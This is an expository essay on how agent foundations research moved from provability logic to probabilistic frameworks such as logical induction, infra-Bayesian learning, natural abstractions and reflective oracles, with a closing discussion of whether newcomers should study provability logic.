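MIRI's researchers started replacing proofs with probabilities while they were still working on proof-based agents. In March 2013, a month before the workshop on cooperation and tiling, they released a draft theory that assigns probabilities to statements about those same probabilities. Most research in agent foundations now starts from probability or learning theory. Self-reference still causes problems there, but researchers handle it with continuous quantities and sets of probability distributions, and they rarely use GL.

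### A probability function that describes itself

Alfred Tarski proved in 1936 that a consistent theory rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it had a formula True with φ ↔ True(φ) for every sentence φ, the diagonal lemma would produce a sentence equivalent to the claim that it is not true. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz tried using probability in place of truth. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), MIRI's announcement of their draft, calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

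Their function P assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about P. It obeys a reflection principle for all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

P therefore gives probability 1 to statements that place its own values within any margin of error, however small, but not to statements of the exact values. This avoids the liar paradox. Take a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) < 1/2". If P(G) were below 1/2, P would give probability 1 to "P(G) < 1/2", and so to G. If P(G) were above 1/2, P would give probability 1 to "P(G) > 1/2", and so probability 0 to G. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) is exactly 1/2. If P also gave probability 1 to "P(G) = 1/2", it would have to give G probability 0, which is again a contradiction.

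Löb's theorem has no direct counterpart here. In PA, a sentence equivalent to its own provability is a theorem. If a sentence is equivalent to "P gives this sentence a probability above 1/2", the reflection principle rules out neither 0 nor 1 as its probability. About a year after the draft appeared, *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* studied such sentences in an attempt to prove a probabilistic version of the theorem.

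The theory was an advance on the problem of truth, but it did not lead to a usable agent. As Yudkowsky explained in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), the proof relies on a fixed-point theorem that shows P should exist without showing how to compute it. P also gives probability 1 to every theorem at once, so it can only describe a reasoner that has finished thinking about mathematics. The procrastination paradox, which Fallenstein also found in this system, was probably the more serious setback, because researchers had hoped to make self-trust safe.

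### Logical induction

A reasoner needs probabilities that change as it thinks, but standard probability theory doesn't allow this for mathematical facts. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from any true statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, and the laws of probability require the reasoner to be as sure of the digit as of the sum. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) weakened those laws just enough to permit doubt about the digit.

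They model beliefs as prices in a market. The definition has three parts:

- A deductive process D releases theorems slowly. On day n it has released a finite set Dₙ, for example all theorems of PA with proofs of at most n characters.
- A market P sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ on every day n. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false.
- A trader T places an order Tₙ each day to buy or sell shares at that day's prices. It must work out its strategy in time polynomial in n, and the size of each order must vary continuously with the prices.

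To measure how well a trader has done, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every assignment W of truth values that is consistent with the theorems released so far. They then collect all the possible values of the trader's holdings, net of the cash it has paid:

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, and W is consistent with Dₙ }

The trader exploits the market if this set is bounded below but not above, so the trader risks a limited sum and can gain without limit. The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. A market that meets the criterion is a logical inductor over D.

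A trader can make money even on sentences that PA never settles. In an example adapted from the paper, shares in "PA is consistent" cost 20 cents and shares in "PA is inconsistent" cost 30 cents. A trader who buys ten of each pays $5. In each remaining world, exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the holdings are worth $10. If the market kept offering such prices, the trader would exploit it.

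The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. The hard part is setting prices when traders react to them. For example, a sentence can be equivalent to "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". A trader that could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price would trade at any price. A continuous strategy that switches from buying to selling has to pass through a price at which the trader does neither, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees suitable prices for all sentences together. The inductor's price for the paradoxical sentence tends to 50 cents.

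Fixed points in GL are unique, but Brouwer's theorem, which needs only continuity, allows several. Someone who moves from GL to logical induction therefore keeps the diagonal lemma and the habit of looking for fixed points, but has to learn a new way to find them.

The criterion implies that if a fast program can write down an endless series of theorems, the inductor's probability for the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, even if the proofs are far too long for the deductive process to have found them by then. This applies to the statements "PA has no proof of a contradiction shorter than n symbols", since PA proves each of them by checking all the short proofs. For the full consistency statement ¬□⊥, which PA can neither prove nor refute if it proves only truths, the inductor's probability converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. Gödel's theorem therefore doesn't prevent the inductor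 from having well-founded confidence in every finite part of the consistency claim.

### What the inductor can say about its later beliefs

The result closest to tiling is the self-trust theorem. Let f(n) be some day after n, chosen by a suitable rule, and let φₙ be a series of sentences that a fast program can write down. Then

Eₙ[1(φₙ) · Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)] ≳ pₙ · Eₙ[Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)]

Eₙ is the expected value according to the prices on day n. The term 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Ind tests whether the later price exceeds pₙ, but it rises continuously from 0 to 1 instead of jumping. The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that vanishes as n grows". Dividing both sides by the expectation on the right shows, roughly, that if the inductor learns that it will later give φ a probability above p, it already gives φ a probability of about p or more.

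The deductive counterpart is □φ → φ, which PA can prove only when it already proves φ. The probabilistic version holds for whole series of sentences the inductor has not settled. It avoids paradox because its test of the later price has no sharp cutoff. Suppose φₙ is equivalent to "the price of φₙ on day f(n) will be below 1/2". If the inductor learned that the later price would be exactly 1/2, it should conclude that φₙ is false, so it would be wrong to defer completely to that price. If it learned only that the later price would be extremely close to 1/2, it would price φₙ at roughly 1/2. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, draws the same comparison with deductive self-trust and says the inductor can access its later beliefs only with limited precision.

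This kind of self-trust is still well short of tiling, which concerns a successor's actions. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm makes no decisions. To choose between successors, an agent would have to consider what would happen if it picked each one, including those it won't pick. For a deterministic program, that means reasoning about outputs that contradict its own source code. Logical inductors may do this sensibly in practice, but no theorem guarantees it, because the probability of a refutable sentence tends to 0 and conditional probabilities given that sentence can then become arbitrary.

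The guarantee also applies only in the limit. An agent has to approve a successor on a particular day, and nobody can compute in advance how long an inductor needs before its self-trust becomes reliable. The theorem covers an inductor's trust in its own later beliefs, but not its trust in a successor with a different algorithm, though replacing the algorithm is the point of self-improvement. Garrabrant and colleagues said that the exact kind of self-trust their inductors achieve deserved its own paper.

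### From one institute to a wider field

The mathematics had thus changed by 2016, before MIRI's institutional changes. In November 2018 MIRI announced new research directions beyond its published work on agent foundations, and in its January 2024 strategy update it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. These decisions were about where MIRI could do the most good, so they are weak evidence about the value of any particular mathematics. But they mean that a reading list MIRI wrote for recruits in the mid-2010s no longer describes the work at a central employer in the field.

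The best single record of current topics is the programme of a March 2026 conference at Carnegie Mellon University. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* lists decision theory, learning theory, abstractions and world models, causality, logical induction, and bounded optimality, which concerns the best behaviour possible with limited computing power. It lists neither provability logic nor tiling. Six broad headings for about 35 people can cover many unlisted topics, and a talk on tiling would fit under decision theory or logical induction. Even so, provability logic lacks the separate heading that logical induction still has ten years after the paper on it.

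The same organisers hold a larger meeting, ILIAD, planned for 150 to 200 people in August 2026. Agent foundations is one of several topics there, along with singular learning theory, a geometric account of how statistical models learn. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, writes that agent foundations researchers are "still working out what mathematical objects are the right ones". Some of the mathematics they use today will therefore probably go out of use as well.

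### Learning in a world too large to model

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda concerns what guarantees an agent can have when the world is too complicated for it to describe in full. Standard guarantees in learning theory often assume realizability, meaning that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly right. Kosoy and Pathak point out in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) that this assumption fails when the environment contains other agents as powerful as the learner.

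Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, uses hypotheses that only partly describe the world. For each action, a hypothesis gives a closed convex set of probability distributions, called a credal set. The environment may follow any distribution in the set, and the distribution may change each time in response to what the agent has done. The agent judges each action by the worst distribution in that action's set.

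Suppose that, according to the true hypothesis, action A pays between 0.2 and 0.9 on average and action B pays exactly 0.5. The worst-case values are 0.2 and 0.5, so the benchmark V* is 0.5. The agent does not know the true hypothesis at the start. Its regret over T rounds is

R = T · V* − (expected total reward)

An agent that settles on B has no regret even if A would have yielded a reward of 0.9 all along. This is a lower standard than doing as well as the best action in hindsight, which can be infeasible. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) cites a family of problems in which regret measured against the best action grows exponentially with the length of the task.

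Appel and Kosoy illustrate their approach with a household robot. Fixed probabilities may describe the furniture and the robot's movements fairly well. People are harder to predict, and their behaviour may depend on how the robot treated them earlier, so the robot's hypotheses give only a set of possibilities for what they will do. Appel and Kosoy prove bounds on regret for a very general class of such problems, but their algorithms can take impractically long to run.

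Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time algorithm for a special case in which actions and outcomes are points in ordinary geometric space, unknown linear equations connect them, and the reward is also linear. The algorithm's regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so its average shortfall per round shrinks roughly as 1/√T. No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. Several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so they probably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

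Their warm-up algorithm illustrates the mathematics. The learner repeats one action for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes. It keeps an ellipsoid that represents the relations between actions and outcomes seen so far, and enlarges it if the new average falls outside. If the ellipsoid allows no outcome for some action, the learner tries that action next. Otherwise, it tries the action with the best worst case. The regret is about T^(2/3), which the full algorithm reduces to √T. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies the approach to reinforcement learning and makes the claim in its title.

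A reader needs probability, linear algebra, convex geometry, online learning and some complexity theory to follow this work, which does not use GL. Both theoretical papers use the symbol □, which could mislead someone who has just studied provability. In these papers, □D means the set of all credal sets over D.

### Concepts that two agents can share

Researchers working on natural abstractions study whether different agents that learn about the same world will form concepts they can translate into one another. If they do, people have a better chance of identifying what an AI system is thinking about. Levine's 2026 survey for mathematicians, *Math for AI Safety*, introduces this question through a result by Richens and Everitt on how an agent's behaviour reveals its model of the world.

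In a simple example, an agent must choose between two treatments. A hidden condition determines which one works, and an experimenter sets the probability α of that condition. As α changes, a competent agent switches treatments where the two have equal expected value. If the experimenter knows what the agent wants, the switching point gives an equation for the effects the agent attributes to the treatments. Richens and Everitt show that enough experiments of this kind recover an approximate causal model from almost any agent that performs well under all of them.

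The recovered model still uses one set of hidden variables, but another agent could make the same predictions with different ones. John Wentworth and David Lorell's theory of natural latents addresses this. Roughly, a hidden variable is natural if it explains all the dependence between parts of the data and if each part is enough to determine it. The bias of a coin nearly satisfies both conditions for two long series of tosses. Neither series helps to predict the other once the bias is known, and either series alone gives a good estimate of the bias. Levine describes the main result as conditions under which the hidden variables of two models with identical predictions must translate into one another, even when the conditions hold only approximately. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation approaches the same question through the way concepts form from an agent's predictions.

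This line of research uses probability, information theory and Bayesian networks, which are graphs that show how random variables depend on one another. It is the furthest from provability logic of all the current lines, because its basic question does not require an agent to reason about itself.

### Ideal learners that meet their equals

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent, considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, updates by Bayes's rule and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is not computable, so its initial hypotheses exclude any environment that contains a second AIXI, such as a game between two AIXI agents.

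Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. Solving it requires a broad and natural class of strategies that includes the best strategy for learning about the class. Ordinary classes fail because a strategy that does well against every member tends to be more complicated than any of them.

Reflective oracles are one approach to the problem. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, where the program may consult the same oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. A program could query the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then do the opposite. Always answering "yes" or always answering "no" would be wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so a random answer is allowed.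 A little imprecision at the boundary removes the paradox, as it does for the reflection principle and the market.

An agent with access to such an oracle can include other agents with the same access among its hypotheses. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak mentioned recent progress with this approach but still counted the grain of truth problem as open. Readers need to know computability theory, Bayesian learning and game theory. Someone who has followed the proof of Löb's theorem will immediately recognise the contrary program, but calculating in GL will not help with the rest.

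### When one learner should trust another

Abram Demski's research is the closest descendant of tiling. In his project description for MATS, a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers, he asks when one learning process with limited computing power should come to trust another. His model has two logical inductors, one for human scientific and philosophical progress and one for progress by AI.

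One natural way to write the question down is to start from the self-trust theorem and let the later beliefs belong to a second inductor Q. The first inductor P trusts Q about φ if

P_now(φ | Q_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

Intuitively, a single inductor has self-trust because traders could buy now and sell later at a profit if today's prices were predictably lower than later ones. This argument requires the purchase and the sale to be in the same market. A trader in P's market cannot sell at Q's prices, so P's trust in Q would need some other basis, such as a record of Q's past accuracy. Even then, the formula would cover only Q's predictions, and an AI system could predict extremely well and still pursue aims that people reject.

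Demski used to study trust mainly through updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations. He now gives that lower priority and studies agents that update on what they see, because they are somewhat closer to what AI companies build. In another description for MATS, he begins with an agent that must trust itself, which he considers the simpler case, though already difficult. The 2025 paper *Understanding Trust* belongs to the same programme. The research uses probability, expected utility and logical induction, and neither description lists provability logic as something applicants should know.

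| Research line | Central question | Recent state | Main mathematics | Does GL appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | What can an agent learn in a world it cannot fully model? | Kosoy and Pathak give a fast learner with regret of about √T | Probability, convex geometry, online learning, complexity theory | No; □ denotes families of credal sets |
| Natural abstractions | When can two agents translate their concepts? | Levine reports conditions that tolerate approximation | Probability, information theory, Bayesian networks | No |
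| Universal induction | Can an ideal learner consider its equals possible? | Kosoy and Pathak report progress with reflective oracles but no general solution | Computability theory, Bayesian learning, game theory | No, though diagonal arguments do |
| Trust between agents | When should one learner trust another? | Demski and colleagues sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility | Probability, expected utility, logical induction | No, though self-referential sentences do |

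### Did the field move beyond tiling?

Researchers have neither solved the problem of how an agent can approve of a successor like itself nor lost interest in it. Demski's programme opens with a closely related case, an agent that trusts itself. The question has widened since 2013. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked how a machine could approve of its own next version, while Demski ultimately wants to know when people can justifiably trust a machine.

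Learning-theoretic work has a similar difficulty with equals. A learner that relies on realizability can handle environments simpler than itself but not, in general, one that contains its equal, much as a proof-based agent can approve of weaker successors more easily than equal ones. The two problems are only analogous. Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove, whereas the grain of truth problem is about which strategies belong to a class, and solving one would not automatically solve the other. Still, the analogy suggests that the trouble with equals did not come only from modelling agents as theorem provers.

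None of the four current lines, however, uses the proof-based formalism to represent an agent's trust by a box or calculate its behaviour in GL. Levine's survey shows the same division. Löb's theorem appears in the part on cooperation between programs, where researchers still actively use proofs, and the part on agents' goals and beliefs uses probability throughout. Levine connects the two subjects by noting that an agent may need a degree of confidence about an unfamiliar program before it has any proof, and offers logical induction as one way to provide it.

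With Fallenstein's series of sound theories, an agent has a proof to support each successor it approves. Logical induction, the newer formalism, covers far more sentences, but its self-trust theorem gives no definite guarantee about any given day. The older results therefore still have an advantage for someone who wants a guarantee about a particular piece of source code before it runs.

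## The case that a newcomer's time is better spent elsewhere

The advantage that proofs still have over probabilities matters only if agents that search for proofs are worth modelling, and Vanessa Kosoy doubts that they are. In September 2019 she and Abram Demski argued publicly about whether capable agents would need to reason in anything like formal logic. Her side is the best published basis for telling newcomers to study something else. Neither of them was discussing what students should read, so the advice also depends on assumptions about a newcomer's aims and time.

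### Judging an agent by what it achieves

Nobody knows in detail how intelligent agents work internally. Kosoy argued that researchers should still be able to say what an intelligent agent *is*, since something made them want to study agents. She therefore starts with properties a good agent should have and then looks for algorithms that have them. The property she uses most often is a regret bound.

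Regret is the gap between an agent's reward and a benchmark, here the reward of the best policy for its actual environment, and a regret bound is a proven upper limit on that gap. Suppose one of two levers pays $1 on every pull and the other never pays, and the agent initially thinks each is equally likely to be the good one. An agent that always pulls the left lever loses nothing if left is good and $1 per round if right is good, so its expected regret over T rounds is T/2 dollars. An agent that tries the left lever once and then stays with whichever lever pays loses at most $1, and its expected regret is 50 cents however long the game lasts.

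Bayesian regret is the average of an agent's regret over the possible environments, weighted by their starting probabilities. It depends only on rewards and those probabilities, so an algorithm that meets a bound on it could contain a theorem prover, a neural network or a lookup table. Under Kosoy's approach, a researcher who wants to put formal logic into an agent must name a desirable property that the logic helps to secure.

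### The link between prediction and reward

Demski replied that this standard might exclude too much. If only reward counts, it isn't obvious why an agent should predict anything. It could keep the strategies that have earned high reward and drop the others, without forecasting what it will see. Yet prediction seems central to intelligence, and practice at predicting somehow helps with the different task of choosing actions. Demski suggested that logical reasoning helps in a similar way, as practice on imagined problems. He added that if we cannot explain why prediction matters using the usual regret bounds, that is a weakness of the bounds.

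Kosoy answered that prediction has a demonstrated role. Many of her proofs use posterior sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts as if it were true, and updates on the result. In the two-lever example, the agent guesses which lever is good, pulls it and knows the answer from then on, so its regret again averages 1/2. The definition of regret does not require predictions, but a method that uses them provably meets the bound. Kosoy knew of no natural model that connects logic to reward in this way, and said she would be very interested to be proved wrong.

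Demski drew his evidence from agents' observable behavior. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess can improve by thinking through possible games before playing any, and a theory of learning from experience alone seems to miss this. Kosoy objected that the agent must first learn the rules from some sequence of observations, and that if learning theory shows some ability to be impossible, no agent has it. Demski agreed that the agent must first learn the rules this way, but claimed that once it knows them, thinking time should limit its play, rather than the number of games it has played.

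Kosoy accepted that computation can sometimes be the bottleneck, so the disagreement with Demski was less about chess than about what would count as explaining it. Demski acknowledged that he had no precise conjecture linking logic to regret. Kosoy therefore had the stronger argument on the evidence they discussed, though a link could still exist even if none was known in 2019.

### Doing the same work without logic

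Agents often need to know what a program will do when they lack the resources to run it to the end. Kosoy thought that any workable way of using proofs for this would turn out to be redundant, because a simpler method without logic could do the same thing. Her example was Turing reinforcement learning, in which a learning agent is attached to a computer and can run any program for a limited time.

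Suppose part of the environment behaves like a short program P₁ that runs slowly. The agent can identify P₁ from a few observations, because it gives simple hypotheses more weight at the start, but P₁'s answers come too late to use. A much longer program P₂ gives the same answers quickly, but the agent would need a huge number of observations of the world to discover it that way. In its spare time, however, the agent can run both programs on many inputs and learn by experiment the mathematical fact that they agree. It can then act on P₂'s answers without further observations.

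Kosoy called this idea half-baked and had not worked out what guarantee it would give. Demski thought it captured part of what he wanted. He also hoped that an agent could get better at judging programs it can't run by practising on programs it can. Kosoy saw merit in this too, but saw no reason to study it with formal logic.

They then discussed the case closest to modal agents, in which players can read each other's source code. Demski wanted a standard of rationality that explains why a single game between such players resembles a repeated one. Kosoy would study a population of learning agents that are paired for successive single games, can read their opponents' code, and learn from experience how to reason about it. She found the model in which agents try to prove theorems "poorly motivated" by comparison, though she did not claim to know whether her learning agents would end up cooperating.

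Her other proposal was a game between programs that must always have an answer ready. The game has a small fixed probability of stopping at every step, and when it stops, each program's current answer becomes its move. One good strategy is to start with "cooperate", simulate the other program, and copy its current answer as soon as the simulation produces one. Two such programs cooperate throughout. According to Kosoy, neither player can gain by switching to another program if the chance of stopping is small enough.

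This strategy needs no proof search, but it gives up some protection. If the game stops with probability 1% at each step and the simulation needs five steps to produce its first answer, the copier will end up cooperating with a program that always defects in about 5% of games. FairBot never cooperates with that program, provided PA proves only truths. Permanent defection by both sides is also stable in Kosoy's game, as in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. She suggested limiting the programs' memory and looking for stricter kinds of equilibrium, but only sketched this approach.

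In an earlier comment, which Demski quoted, Kosoy conceded that the only class of decision problems she was unsure how to handle with her approach was superrationality, in which players cooperate because they reason alike. She also saw little evidence that MIRI's approach had succeeded there. That judgement seems harsh, since FairBot achieves unexploitable cooperation in its idealised setting, and neither of her alternatives came with a comparable theorem.

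### Puzzles that a learner may never face

A broader complaint in the same earlier comment was that decision theorists typically give an agent a finished model of its situation and ask what it should do, but a real agent has to learn its model, and some puzzles change once that learning is included.

Newcomb's problem is Kosoy's main example. A predictor offers an agent two boxes. The first visibly contains $1,000, and the second contains $1 million only if the predictor expected the agent to leave the first box behind. Philosophers disagree about whether to take both boxes or only the second. If the game is repeated, a standard learning agent learns to take only the second box because that gets it the million, without any theory about how its choice relates to the prediction.

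Demski agreed with much of this, but he wanted the agent to be able to find similar cases by thinking, without the designer having to supply a long series of Newcomb problems. He later added that the agent might meet the predictor very rarely. If it values $1 million at the next meeting less than $1,000 now, it may take both boxes each time, while wishing it had committed beforehand to taking one. Repetition therefore solves the problem only for agents that are patient enough.

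Another later remark of Demski's supports Kosoy's side. In his Troll Bridge puzzle, a proof-based agent refuses to cross a bridge because it concludes, by a version of Löb's argument, that crossing would lead a troll to blow the bridge up. After Kosoy began developing infra-Bayesianism, Demski wrote that it was unclear how to construct an interesting version of the puzzle for an agent that doesn't respect logic in this way. In the obvious translation for an ordinary learning agent, the troll destroys the bridge only when the agent is exploring at random, which loses most of what made the puzzle interesting. He denied that the puzzle contained an argument that agents *must* respect logic. A newcomer could reasonably conclude that some of the problems studied with provability logic come from the choice to model agents as provers.

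### What a model can explain before it is useful

Demski's more general defence was that a model can clarify something before it improves any regret bound. People estimate how likely an unproved mathematical claim is to be true, and logical induction gave him an account of what doing this well would mean. He admitted that the algorithm is far too slow to be how people do it. He considered whether logical induction also helps a learner earn more reward an important but separate question.

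He was right that these are separate questions, and Kosoy's experience partly supports him. She said that logical induction had influenced her to stop insisting on complete Bayesian models and work with hypotheses that describe only part of the world, but she didn't think the logic was the important part.

But Demski's example is logical induction, which replaces proofs with prices. This gives a newcomer good reason to study probability and markets, and perhaps to follow the proof of Löb's theorem once, but little reason to learn the fixed-point theorem of GL or the proof of Solovay's theorem. A reader could agree with Demski on every point and still spend very little time on provability logic.

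Kosoy's argument does not settle that question by itself either. Even if proof-based agents are poor models of real ones, the logic could still be worth learning for another reason, such as the habits of thought it teaches. Her argument becomes advice to newcomers only if they mainly want to contribute to theories of agents, the logic does little for them outside those theories, and they would use the saved time for something better. She did not defend any of these assumptions in the exchange. Her later papers on regret bounds don't use GL, and neither do the projects for which Demski now recruits researchers. This is good evidence of what the two find useful, but weaker evidence of what they would advise a student to learn.

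### Did MIRI oversell the results?

This doubt predates Kosoy. In *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, argued that theorists often leave easy and important results undiscovered for decades. One of his examples was the self-describing probability function that Christiano and others had announced that year. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student with experience in machine learning and program verification, replied that the result was interesting but that MIRI had oversold it.

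Steinhardt thought the motivation from Löb's theorem failed in concrete cases. People predict their own future behaviour reasonably well without the theorem causing problems, and software engineers routinely prove facts about programs, although no general method can do so for every program. He was equally unimpressed by modal agents. He thought new theorems were easy to find because MIRI had invented that form of decision theory and nobody else used it. He compared this to inventing mathematical objects in high school and studying their properties for fun.

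Muehlhauser replied that he had cited the result as one of the best from MIRI's first workshops and had not meant to call it a breakthrough. Steinhardt looked for other examples of MIRI exaggerating, did not quickly find any, and conceded that he might have been wrong about that. This weakens the charge of overselling but not his doubts about the research direction.

Christiano agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the result. But he defended the problem behind it, because no formal framework could yet express the thought "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". People do reason this way, but that does not explain how they do it. He also accepted that modal agents were a toy problem on which one should expect fast progress.

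Benja Fallenstein answered more specifically that a machine that improves itself might make a billion small changes to its own code. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of doing serious damage, about a thousand of them will, so ordinary careful judgement isn't good enough. Steinhardt proposed that the machine choose only changes that are easy to check. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, make a cautious map of which groups can lead to which, and verify the new program against the map.

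Fallenstein replied that MIRI had started from the same idea of requiring a proof for each change. The problem comes later, because the first machine must have grounds to trust the millionth machine, which a much cleverer machine will have designed on principles the first cannot understand. The first machine can't check that design in detail, so it has to trust its successors in general, which is where the Löbian obstacle arises.

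Steinhardt still wanted a concrete example of the obstacle. He expected that some kind of reasoning closer to human thought would avoid the theorem and be safe enough. Fallenstein thought this was possible but unlikely. In answers that Open Philanthropy published in 2016, a MIRI researcher conceded that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and wrote that such systems need not resemble theorem provers any more than people do.

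Both sides had a point. Christiano and Fallenstein had identified a problem that nobody understood, how an agent can trust its successor, and researchers are still working on it. Steinhardt doubted that formal proof was the place to start, and the field has largely moved in his direction. His doubt matters more to someone choosing what to study now, because a problem can remain open after researchers have moved on from the tools they first used on it.

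### Sunk cost and opportunity cost

Only opportunity cost, the best alternative use of the time or money still available, should affect a decision about whether to learn provability logic. People who say that it was, or wasn't, a good investment often confuse this with sunk cost, which is time or money already spent that can't be recovered.

A researcher who learned GL in 2014 can apply it to a new problem with little extra effort, so it may be sensible for them to keep using it, whether or not learning it was a good use of their time. A newcomer would have to spend the time to learn it first. A trained researcher's continued use of GL is therefore weak evidence that anyone else should learn it. People may also recommend a subject partly because they struggled to learn it.

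How much time a newcomer needs depends on how deeply they study provability logic. Suppose someone comfortable with proofs can study six hours a week for fifty weeks, or 300 hours in total. They would also like to take a master's course in learning theory worth 7.5 European credits, or about 190 to 225 hours.

| Depth of provability logic | Hours on the logic | Hours left | Is there time for the course? |
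|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 300 | Yes, with 75 to 110 hours to spare |
| Acquaintance | 10 to 20 | 280 to 290 | Yes, with 55 to 100 hours to spare |
| Working knowledge | 30 to 60 | 240 to 270 | Yes, with 15 to 80 hours to spare |
| Deep training | 120 to 225 | 75 to 180 | No |

This learner would have to give up the whole course to fit in deep training. The table also omits the first serious logic course that deep training requires, which alone would take more than the year.

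The course in learning theory is also more widely useful. All four main current lines of research use probability and none uses GL, so the course will help a newcomer who doesn't yet know which of them to join. Learning the logic first is a bet on a particular kind of problem, made when the newcomer knows least about which problems they will work on.

The argument is much weaker against lighter study. Acquaintance with provability logic takes so few hours that nobody could learn another subject properly in the same time. Moving from acquaintance to working knowledge takes perhaps 20 to 40 more hours, enough for a few chapters on online learning or a small machine learning experiment. Whether either would be a better use of the time depends on what the learner already knows. Someone with a doctorate in statistics would gain less from those chapters than someone who has never studied probability,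 and so gives up less by studying the logic instead.

Some critics would steer newcomers away from theory and towards experiments. One reader of Altair's recent essay on agent foundations complained that mathematical models of agents can be elegant and rigorous without applying to any real system, and that only experiments reveal which ones do. Another reader objected that Turing machines and information theory also began as mostly theoretical work. The first reader's complaint applies to regret bounds as much as to GL, so anyone who finds it convincing should spend the 300 hours on machine learning rather than on Kosoy's mathematics.

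The alternatives have also improved. In a discussion around the time of MIRI's early workshops, a staff member recalled very able people asking where to begin when he had no written research agenda to give them. Logic problems gave such people something definite to work on, though another participant doubted even then that the problems would draw people into AI safety work. A newcomer today can choose from several active research lines, each with open problems and its own literature, and so gives up more by studying logic than a newcomer did then.

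A newcomer loses little by waiting to learn provability logic until a project needs it. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance of eventually needing deep training, which takes 120 to 225 hours. If they wait, they will spend only 12 to 23 hours on average, plus some delay to the project that needs it. Critch learned the standard machinery while working on his own theorem, so learning it when needed is possible. However, a newcomer who waits must be able to recognise a problem about provability when they meet one, and somebody who has never seen Löb's theorem may not.

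## The case that it teaches careful thought about self-reference

A newcomer can put off learning provability logic until a project needs it, but only if they can tell when one does. Studying the logic could teach them to notice the traps in self-reference, even if nobody ever builds an agent that searches for proofs. For someone who shares Kosoy's doubts about proof-based agents, this may be the best remaining reason to study it.

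Patrick LaVictoire, a co-author of the paper on modal agents, came closest to making this case. In March 2015 MIRI's *New report* announced his lecture notes, *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*. He wrote them for people who could write proofs and programs but had never studied logic, to explain why so many MIRI papers cite a theorem from 1955. His short answer was that Löb's theorem illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises "when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe".

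A program that decides whether to replace its own code has to reason about itself, and so does a program whose opponent is reading its code. Each program's output is one of the facts it reasons about, and its conclusions can change that output. A chess program never has to reason this way, because nothing on the board depends on what it concludes about itself.

LaVictoire's claim was about agents, so the claim that studying the theorem makes a *person* think more carefully needs separate evidence.

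### Looking under the streetlight first

Some of LaVictoire's readers on LessWrong shared Steinhardt's doubts. One asked why anyone should expect agents to work by deduction, when nothing in the AI or cognitive science literature suggested it. Another pointed out that numerical methods often solve particular cases of problems that pure mathematics cannot solve in general, and asked why this problem had to be solvable in pure logic.

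LaVictoire answered the second reader that MIRI studied deterministic programs in formal systems because theorems are easier to prove there. He compared this to looking under the streetlight before walking further into the dark. He hoped many of the phenomena researchers found would persist once they added randomness, limited computation and other realistic features. His main example was the bounded version of Löb's theorem, which lets programs cooperate even when proof length is limited, as long as the limits are large enough.

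This defence depends on somebody later checking whether the problems found with provability logic also arise for agents that reason with probabilities. So far, the procrastination paradox has carried over to such agents, but the Löbian obstacle apparently has not.

### Two mistakes the logic helps people catch

The discussion of LaVictoire's notes has good examples of the errors that provability logic teaches people to avoid. One reader had tried for 15 minutes to see the link between Löb's theorem and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, without success. Another reader tried to help with roughly this argument. Suppose mathematics never proves a contradiction, which we can write as ¬□⊥ or, equivalently, □⊥ → ⊥. By the rules of provability we get □(□⊥ → ⊥), and Löb's theorem then gives □⊥.

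If this were right, the consistency of mathematics would imply that mathematics proves a contradiction, so mathematics would have to be inconsistent. The mistake is adding a box to ¬□⊥. Necessitation allows a box around a theorem, but ¬□⊥ was only a supposition, and it can be true without being provable. At level 1, for example, ¬□⊥ is true and □¬□⊥ is false. The argument has to start by supposing that mathematics *proves* its own consistency. Anyone who has learned to distinguish truth from provability will look for this mistake.

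The other example concerns the difference between what a theory states and what an agent does with its theorems. A reader suggested that an agent need not prove that its successor is reliable, only that its successor's decisions are reliable if its own are. One commenter objected that a theory that assumes its own consistency is inconsistent. Another saw that the reader had meant to change only the agent's rule for acting, not its axioms. The agent would take an action whenever it could prove "if my theory is consistent, this action is good".

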